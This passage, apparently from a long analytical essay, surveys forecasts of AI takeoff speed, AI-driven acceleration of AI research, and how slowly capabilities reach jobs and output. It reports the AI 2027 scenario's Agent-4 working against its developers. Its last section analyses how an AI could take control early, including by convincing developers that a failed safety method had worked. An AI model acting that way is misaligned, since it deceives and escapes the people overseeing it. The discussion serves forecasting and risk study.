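He modeled takeoff in terms of a distance and a speed. The distance is the gap in effective compute between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He estimated this gap at 10,000-fold but thought it could be anywhere from tenfold to 100-million-fold. The speed is the combined growth of algorithm quality, computing power per dollar, and spending on the largest training run. More research improves the first two, with diminishing returns. Both improve faster as AI takes over research tasks, although the tasks AI still can't do limit the speedup.

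| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with AI doing no research | 8 |
| Full model, with AI still doing no research | About 12 |
| Full model, with AI taking over research tasks | About 5 |
| Median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs | About 3 |

Letting AI do research cuts the full model's estimated time by more than half. The results vary widely around the median, with a tenth of the runs finishing within 0.8 years and another tenth taking more than 12.5 years.

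This three-year figure covers the approach to AGI. Davidson's best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence was less than a year. He reasoned that AGI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten, when the efficiency of AI software was already doubling roughly once a year. He had studied this step less closely, and Trammell's objection applies to it directly, because Davidson assumed that a suddenly much larger workforce could be used productively.

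Davidson expected AI's impact to lag behind its abilities nearly everywhere except in AI research. If AI does what its developers intend, he thought, its deployment would take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, while the corresponding gain in ability would take about three. AI companies face few regulatory obstacles to using AI in their own research, so he expected its impact there to follow its abilities closely. A company might also spend its computing power on improving its best model instead of selling access to it. In his model, AI could therefore transform AI research while most of the economy had changed little, without the sudden jumps that Yudkowsky expected.

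Nobody has directly measured the distance in the model, and Davidson relied on loose comparisons such as the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. He also left out delays between developing and deploying AI, and assumed that AGI would come from improving and enlarging existing kinds of system.

### What the public sees in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story about the software loop. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which builds a series of models called Agents and focuses on making them good at AI research.

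| Date in the scenario | Inside OpenBrain | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The company builds enormous data centres | Assistants that can order food but often fail |
| 2026 | Agent-1 makes algorithms improve 50% faster | A cheap version of Agent-1 disrupts the job market for junior programmers; share prices rise by 30%; 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress, and Chinese spies steal it | Older models, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself |
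| March–June 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding, and most of the human researchers can no longer contribute much | Older models |
| July 2027 | Work on the next model continues | OpenBrain announces AGI and sells a smaller version of Agent-3; firms almost stop hiring programmers |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher and makes about a year's progress each week | The smaller version of Agent-3 |
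| October 2027 | Staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them | A newspaper publishes a leaked memo, and there is an outcry |

The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps using Agent-4, and superintelligence exists by the end of 2027. In the other, it stops using Agent-4 and builds a safer successor first.

By the time superintelligence arrives in this story, the public has watched programmers lose work for about a year and has had access to a product that its maker calls AGI for about five months. But the public sees each stage late. OpenBrain's researchers work with Agent-3 for several months before anyone outside the company can buy even a reduced version, and Agent-4 is already doing the research by the time of the leak. T, counted from Agent-4, is only three or four months. Most employers could do little more in that time than freeze hiring.

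A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent without making it probable. This scenario's short T depends on algorithms improving about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, and limits on experiments, training time and coordination would matter most at that speed.

### A new kind of algorithm

Davidson and the AI Futures Project both expect superintelligence to grow out of systems like today's. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that it will probably come from a different kind of algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. His evidence is the human brain. People invented language, science and industry without earlier writing to imitate, so some learning algorithm can do this. He thinks that algorithm is fairly simple at its core.

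Language models became useful while they were still weak because they imitate human writing. A system that copies what competent people say will get many things right before it can work them out for itself. Early versions of an algorithm that had to work everything out for itself might learn to play simple games and be of no interest to any business. Byrnes argued that by the time a version understood the world well enough to be useful, it would need only a little more research to reach superintelligence. Companies would already own the chips to run it, having bought them for language models.

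If he is right, the new kind of AI would have almost no period of moderate usefulness, so both L and T would be very short. It wouldn't need to improve itself either, since a small group of people might do the remaining research. Trammell's limits therefore offer less protection here than in *AI 2027*, where the speed comes from coordinating hundreds of thousands of AI researchers.

Language models might still have thrown the world into turmoil by the time this superintelligence arrived, but their effects on jobs or output would not show how close the new algorithm was. The argument's main weakness is that nobody can say what the algorithm is, and language models have meanwhile acquired many abilities that critics once thought required a new one. On the other hand, automated researchers trained with today's methods might discover it.

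### How much AI research does AI already do?

In 2023 the software loop was hypothetical, but by 2026 Anthropic was publishing figures on parts of it. In June 2026 *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer at the company was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

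As Anthropic acknowledged, writing eight times as much code doesn't mean getting eight times as much research done. Researchers also decide what to test and interpret the results, and once coding takes almost no effort, they may write code that wasn't worth their time before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used several standard economic models to calculate how much the extra code would raise a researcher's total output. In all of them, output more than doubles if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

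Claude was strongest where someone else had set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic's best model achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In a longer project, teams of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, however, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

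Choosing a direction was harder for Claude. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showing Claude the work up to that point and asking for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how things had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The increase shows that Claude's judgement was improving, but not that it was better than the researchers', because Anthropic had deliberately picked human mistakes.

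Anthropic published a broader measure in September. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work AI had led, and people still supervised that work. The 26% figure depends on how the raters define leading, but a change in definitions can't easily explain such a large rise in six months.

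None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Anthropic's staff estimated in March that Claude had quadrupled their output. METR (2026) warned in May that such surveys are weak evidence because few people answer them, the questions are coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. A METR team then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

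The team found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear right answers.

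*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of overall progress requires a far larger speed-up in researchers' own work. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If those matter equally, labour must become about nine times as productive, because nine is the square of three. Cotra started from a range of two to three times for algorithms, which gave four to nine times for labour. She raised this to roughly ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

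Cotra's estimate depends on assuming that σ is 1. Whatever σ is, though, faster researchers could hardly have doubled the pace of progress if experiments had already been a severe bottleneck. The investigators also saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the following year. We can infer less about a later stage, when the AI workforce might be thousands of times larger, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

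New training methods, which can speed up progress without any help from AI, may also explain at least part of the speed-up. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated compared with a steady trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's investigators thought that other causes had probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, but that AI assistance had since become the main cause. Anthropic redacted their reasons for that conclusion too.

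Davidson had earlier guessed that by the time AI could readily do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by 1.3 to 1.8 times. If the investigators are right, Anthropic had reached the top of that range by October 2026. L may therefore have been running for some time, but T had not begun, because people still led most of the company's research.

### How the forecasts moved

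The *AI 2027* team has repeatedly revised its dates. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Two months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up. By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

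The November investigation brought them closer together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from its results that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather do without all its human researchers than without the AI, so its arrival is close to when T begins. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A simple model by Davidson, which they also consulted, gives about a year to superintelligence if the software loop accelerates.

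These forecasts deserve some caution. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high, and the forecasters had not worked out which of their assumptions had failed. They published quickly and warned that their calculations might contain errors. Still, several cruder methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs led to late 2027, and extending the staff's own estimates of their productivity led to mid-2028. These methods rely on some of the same evidence from one company, so their agreement provides less support than it would if they were independent.

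### What outsiders can see

Anthropic's charts of coding output show that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview before the company released it. Such a delay exists whenever a company tests a model before selling it, but it matters more when the model helps to build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explained that someone who plotted only Anthropic's public models could see a steady trend with a single jump when Mythos appeared, whereas the trend itself bends upwards once the unreleased models are included. People outside the company could therefore have followed every product launch and still missed the acceleration.

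Outsiders also get much less out of the models they do have. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times the computing power ordinary users get. A customer with the same model as an Anthropic researcher may therefore see only a fraction of what it can do.

AI research inside the labs was only partly secret in 2026. Anthropic published several measures of its own automation and let in outside investigators, whose conclusions were public. But the company had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so as not to help competitors. The investigators also didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

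Even Anthropic and its reviewers disagreed about how close its models were to automating research. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research, and its August risk report covered the models it had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR published that judgement in November, nearly four months after the mid-July date, a delay about as long as T in *AI 2027*.

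## How long does a new AI capability take to show up in jobs and output?

Before a new AI capability can affect jobs and output outside the AI companies, a firm has to build a product around it, other firms have to buy the product, and their staff have to change how they work. The time this takes is the diffusion lag, D.

### What causes the lag

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, divide the process into four stages in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Invention yields new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the slower change in work processes, organisations, laws and norms that makes the product matter. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matches each stage with a kind of evidence: benchmarks for new methods, studies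 of how much products help their users, surveys of early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage. A record benchmark score and flat productivity statistics can both be accurate because they describe different stages.

Reliability causes much of the delay. Second Thoughts' blog post *Lab vs. Life* quotes the essay's example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, so the score is weak evidence that the model could do a lawyer's job. Mistakes also become more likely as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time, compared with 82% at 99% per step and 98% at 99.9%. A product can therefore stay too unreliable to use for years and then become useful after a fairly small improvement.

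Regulators and customers want a track record when mistakes can kill, and building one takes time. Epic, a hospital software company, had a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that they still meet resistance even though they are safer than human drivers. A new drug must go through years of clinical trials, however quickly AI finds the molecule.

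Surveys of adoption can make the lag look shorter than it is, because trying a tool is different from depending on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, a faster spread than that of personal computers at a similar stage. But most people used it rarely. It accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. These figures are more than two years old.

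Firms also have to reorganise, and the standard historical example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but many early buyers of electric motors replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked.

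Electric motors supplied less than 5% of American factories' mechanical power around 1900 and about half around 1920, according to Paul David, the economic historian who popularized the comparison between electrification and computers in 1990. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. A firm that gives its employees a chatbot but doesn't change its procedures is like a factory owner who installed an electric motor but kept the shafts that had distributed power from the steam engine.

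Firms have to pay for reorganising before they earn anything from it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier research which found that large investments in computing between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also redesigned workflows, developed new skills and let more people make decisions. Economists call spending on these changes complementary investment, because the technology is worth little without it.

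### A bottleneck in numbers

Even a perfectly reliable tool may add little to output if it speeds up only one stage of the work. An imaginary firm has 60 people drafting contracts and 40 checking them, and it produces 100 contracts a week. If AI makes the drafters ten times as fast but nobody switches roles, the firm still produces 100 contracts a week, because the checkers can't check any more than before.

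To produce more, the firm has to move people. Each contract now takes 0.06 weeks of one person's time to draft and 0.4 weeks to check. The firm can therefore produce

100 / (0.06 + 0.4) ≈ 217 contracts a week

with 13 people drafting and 87 checking. But 47 drafters must first learn to be checkers. If drafting took no time at all, the firm could still produce only 250.

Suppose instead that customers want no more than 100 contracts. The firm then needs only 46 people, so AI can eliminate more than half of its jobs without changing its output. D can therefore be shorter for employment than for output, or longer if the firm grows and retrains its staff.

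### The normal-technology position

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. Slow adoption alone can't establish this, because an AI company could build superintelligence while everyone else was still adopting older products. They therefore also argue that further invention has to wait until people use what has already been invented.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare chess with driving. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. A self-driving car can't learn everything it needs that way, because its developers don't know in advance what will go wrong on real streets. Second Thoughts mentions Waymo cars that crowded into the same parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is closer to driving. Companies keep much of their knowledge secret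 and never write down much of the rest. To learn something new about drugs or economic policy, researchers may have to experiment on people, and societies limit such experiments for good reason. If this is right, each round of progress has to wait until people have used the results of the last one, and a long D makes L and T long too.

They also think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can do at many important tasks, and that people are already near the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They expect people to stay in charge and to spend a growing share of their working time telling AI what to do and checking the results. This is partly a recommendation, because they want regulators to help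 keep people in control.

The claim that invention must wait for use is weakest for AI research. Anthropic can test training ideas on its own chips without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. METR's investigation suggests that AI is already speeding up the company's research. The claim is much more plausible for medicine, law or management, where the evidence comes from patients, courts and employees.

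In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated the position when they announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want to test whether AI can automate AI research. They doubt that existing tests can show this, because most use tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. In their first trial, leading AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This is evidence that AI can't yet fully automate research, but it doesn't rule out a large speed-up while people still choose the problems, which is roughly what METR found.

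Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat bottlenecks as fixed. If clinical trials delay the benefits of AI-designed drugs, the researchers ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, D is partly a political choice, because reformers can shorten it and people who want to protect existing professions can lengthen it.

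### How the same lag supports opposite conclusions

Suppose the diffusion lag is ten years. If AI needs 40 years to get from its first potentially large effects to superintelligence, then L + T − D is 30, and society has 30 years of visible change in which to adjust. If AI needs only four years, the result is −6, so superintelligence arrives six years before those effects would have become noticeable. The two cases differ in whether a fast feedback loop can run without firms, hospitals and regulators, which behave the same way in both.

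Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, so they take the lag to mean that change will be gradual. Yudkowsky agrees that institutions are slow but expects a fast takeoff, so he takes the lag to mean that little will happen before the takeoff. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. One reason is that better evidence of slow adoption makes each side more confident of its own conclusion.

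Christiano objected to treating D as fixed. His 2018 essay responded to the argument that AI's impact will arrive in a jump because today's AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast. He thought that AI of intermediate ability would take an intermediate time to deploy. People now have to adapt each system to its setting, and often the setting to the system. A new employee adapts much faster, by reading instructions and asking colleagues, and AI should gradually become able to do the same. D would then shrink as AI improved, so some disruption could come before superintelligence even if L + T were only a few years.

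He also considered how a steadily shrinking lag could still produce a shock, which he called the "sonic boom" argument. Suppose firms need six years to deploy the AI of 2026, five years for the AI of 2027, four for the AI of 2028, and so on. Every generation then comes into use in 2032, and the public sees six years of progress at once. If the lag shrank even faster, newer systems would come into use before older ones, and firms would do better to wait. Christiano expected firms to avoid this. He argued that most deployment time goes into making a system more useful, so a firm can usually deploy a worse version sooner.

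How far his reply succeeds depends on what causes the delay:

| Cause of delay | Would more capable AI shorten it? |
|---|---|
| Unreliable results | Yes, directly |
| Unwritten knowledge inside firms | Largely, if AI can learn on the job as a new employee does |
| Old procedures and organisation | Partly; new firms can start without them |
| Laws, licences and liability | Only if officials change the rules or trust AI's evidence |
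| Clinical trials and other slow experiments | Partly, through better choice and design of experiments |
| Power plants, factories and machinery | Little, until robots can do much of the building |

Second Thoughts adds that small new companies, countries with few rules, or firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might adopt AI early and take business from the rest. Competition would then spread AI faster than most managers would have chosen. This works best in industries where a newcomer needs little equipment and no licence, which is true of software but not of hospitals or electricity grids.

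Christiano's reply is therefore strong for work done on a computer and weaker for most of the physical economy. It also requires companies to sell their more capable systems, because D can't shrink for anyone else if they keep the best ones for their own research.

### What happened to programmers' output

Programming is a good place to measure the lag, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records at every stage of their work. They save bundles of changes called commits, then submit them to colleagues as a pull request, which a reviewer approves or rejects. Someone later packages the approved changes into a release for users.

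*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. Among developers who had adopted all three, output rose at every stage from writing code to shipping it, but much less at the later stages.

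| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues then looked for the extra software in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps were poor or people needed time to discover them, and the data couldn't distinguish between the two.

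They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate that σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, so the two are very poor substitutes. At that value, if the two inputs start out equally important, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Additional code soon adds almost nothing to output unless AI also takes over some of the reviewing and releasing.

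Newer tools have begun to do that. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, compared with 30% for all three generations of tools together. The bottleneck therefore moved between 2022 and 2026, though slowly compared with the growth in code. The study covers mostly public projects and leaves out software companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit may lie.

A study by He and colleagues tracked 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The firm paid for the tools and didn't limit how much anyone used them.

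The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month to 44. Comparing developers with their own past and with colleagues in the same month gives a more cautious estimate of a 46% increase due to AI. Some other statistical methods gave smaller effects. The announcement itself changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to roughly one and a half times the old level after three months and twice the old level after nine. Even with eager managers and free access, the gain took most of a year to develop.

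AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. The older repositories also used older technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the pattern resembles electrification, in which new factories gained more than old ones.

The extra pull requests also needed reviewing, and each reviewer's load doubled. By the end, people reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI systems reviewed about 84%, up from 19%. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, although many defects would not show up in that measure.

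The checkers in the contracts example could do no more than before, but within months this company gave much of its checking to AI and accepted less human scrutiny. That supports Christiano's view that firms will give up some quality for speed. However, a pull request is an intermediate product, and nobody measured whether the company's customers got twice as much useful software. The app store results suggest that they may not have.

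He and his colleagues regard their company as an unusually favourable case, and programming is probably the occupation where AI is most advanced. If gains take nine months to develop there, and most of them don't reach the final product, other occupations will probably take longer. But the data end in spring 2026, and later models may do more of the work that still required people then.

### Three paths to 2030

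In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) forecast the American economy under different assumptions about AI capability and adoption. They don't say how likely each scenario is. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the working paper in September.

The model divides the economy into tasks and sorts workers into two groups. AI can affect only the tasks of cognitive workers, such as managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up 62% of the workforce. Workers displaced by AI look for work, mostly among the other occupations. The main inputs are the share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it helps, how much of its use replaces a worker, and how many new tasks it creates for people. Two more inputs set how hard it is to change occupation and how quickly occupations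 that are growing advertise jobs.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is in use on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when it is | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
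| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| Annual growth in output (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of the work in them. That is 1.4% of all work. A simple approximation shows how large gains on individual tasks become small gains for the economy:

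productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of tasks affected, d is how often people use AI for them, and a is the gain on each use, measured as a natural logarithm. In the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%, even though AI makes the work it is used for 57% more productive. Output rises more, by 8.3%, because firms also invest in more capital.

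The formula also isolates the effect of slow adoption. With the extreme scenario's capabilities, the productivity gain is about 14% at that scenario's 60% rate of use, but only about 5% at the modest scenario's 20%. Because m and d are always multiplied together, we can't tell from output figures alone whether AI is weak but constantly used or powerful but rarely used. Weak growth in 2030 would therefore be poor evidence that AI was still weak.

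Even the extreme path falls slightly short of the growth needed to double output in four years, Christiano's threshold for a slow takeoff. It would still be plainly visible, since American unemployment peaked at a little under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis. But whether the disruption appears mainly as unemployment or as lower pay depends on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive workers' pay adjusts fairly slowly. If it adjusted immediately, overall unemployment in the extreme scenario would be only 3.1%, but cognitive workers' wages would be 42% lower than without AI.

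Almost all of the difference between the paths appears after 2027, the year the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher. If the model and the forecasters are both right, then when AI takes over AI research, economic statistics will not yet show clearly which path the economy is on.

The model does not account for superintelligence. It stops in 2030, leaves out advances in robotics, and includes no loop in which research improves AI. Automated research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, though Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound. A user of the model could represent self-improving AI only by choosing a larger value for a. The extreme scenario is therefore a forecast of rapid automation without an intelligence explosion.

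### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the full study under the same title as working paper 2026-07. The study counts five groups because it separates employees of AI companies from policy researchers.

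Economists gave a 47% chance that a "moderate" scenario would best describe 2030. In that scenario, AI can run research laboratories with some supervision and complete programming tasks that take a person five days. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses everyone at many tasks and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive. Robots in the rapid scenario do nearly all housework and factory work faster than people.

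Despite expecting such advances, the median respondent in every group forecast economic growth of only 2.5% a year, slightly above the roughly 2% typical of medium-run forecasts from governments and companies. Economists expected growth of 3.5% a year if the rapid scenario came true, and the working paper reports about 4% for experts as a whole. In that scenario, economists also expected unemployment of 6% and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62.6% to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

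Many economists explained their forecasts by pointing to the decades between the spread of electricity, cars and personal computers and the resulting gains in productivity. Others mentioned slow construction of power plants and data centres, ageing populations, trade wars, and the lack of precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the model of Korinek and colleagues. In their extreme scenario, AI does about half of today's cognitive work, robotics does not advance rapidly, and growth exceeds 15%. The survey's rapid scenario includes more capable AI and excellent robots, yet the economists expected less than a quarter of that growth. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, and put each person's answers into their model. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, about twice what the public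 predicted when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about growth directly. The samples and dates differ, but people may well hold expectations about AI that imply faster growth than they would predict if asked.

In the working paper's analysis, experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would exist. New evidence of rapid technical progress would therefore settle only part of the dispute. The respondents answered before METR published its findings on Anthropic, but most of the reasons they gave for expecting delay concern what happens outside AI companies.

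The survey had no separate scenario for superintelligence. Respondents chose the description closest to what they expected by 2030, so anyone who expected superintelligence by then would have had to choose the rapid scenario. A few wrote that AI might cause human extinction, or that the United States might no longer exist. The numerical forecasts mostly don't reflect such outcomes. For 2050, two decades after AI surpasses everyone at many tasks in the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% range for annual growth was 1% to 7%.

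## Could control be lost before economic growth speeds up?

Christiano defines a slow takeoff by the growth of world output. Kokotajlo thinks this directs attention to the wrong date. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he argues that the date that matters for anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could happen years before any AI holds political power.

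Kokotajlo gives three examples. A company might be containing a superhuman AI that it doesn't know how to make safe, while rivals are about to release their own and there is no time to dissuade them. Weak AI systems might earn so much money that politicians refuse to slow their development. AI that is good only at persuasion might make public debate so tribal that governments and AI companies stop listening to warnings. The second example is a problem for the hope that disruption will prompt action, because the disruption itself would make politicians less willing to act. Kokotajlo also says that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

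### Two effects with separate delays

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, starts from the fact that faster growth would be an effect of AI's abilities. He doubted that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, would speed up the world economy within about twenty years. By faster growth he meant something like 9% a year or more, at which output doubles in about eight years. A point of no return would also be an effect of AI's abilities, though perhaps of different ones, and each effect would follow after its own delay. People therefore lose control before growth speeds up if

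P + p < G + g

where P is the date when AI becomes able to cause a point of no return, p is the delay before it does so, G is the date when AI becomes able to speed up growth, and g is the delay before it does that. The last of these is the diffusion lag for output.

Suppose AI that could triple the growth rate exists in 2028, but firms need six years to put it to use, so growth speeds up in 2034. Suppose also that AI that could take control appears in 2031 and needs one year to do so. People would then lose control in 2032, two years before growth speeds up, even though the AI needed for growth came first. If firms needed only three years, growth would speed up in 2031, and people would have a year's warning before losing control.

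Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two effects to arrive together has to show that both require similar abilities and involve similar delays. He is right that nothing guarantees this. But uncertainty about these four quantities doesn't favour either order, and he accepted in the essay that growth might speed up first. In a later review of the essay, he made the stronger claim that the point of no return will probably come first. That claim depends on the particular ways that point could be reached.

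### Ways to lose control early

In the classic fast takeoff, all the important abilities arrive almost together, and growth speeds up shortly after people lose control. If the abilities arrive separately, the ones that bring power may come before or after the ones that bring growth. Kokotajlo concludes that in both cases growth is a poor guide to when control is lost.

An AI might also win political or military control while the economy still looks normal. The skills needed for politics or war could turn out to be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy. Firms won't replace workers with a more expensive AI, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a brilliant AI adviser. To speed up the economy, companies must also design and test products, build factories and overcome resistance from established competitors. Kokotajlo later added Yudkowsky's suggestion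 that regulation could keep AI from changing the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the rules.

The AI might be able to take control without conquering anything, because its opponents might be a small group of researchers whom powerful people already ignore. It would only need those people to keep ignoring the researchers. If the method meant to make the AI safe had failed, it would have to convince its developers that the method had worked, and many respected people would probably be saying so anyway. A company or government project that dismissed the risks could win the same argument with much weaker AI.

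Kokotajlo's other scenarios need no takeover at first:

- Rival superpowers keep their best AI research to themselves, so technology that could raise growth never reaches the market.
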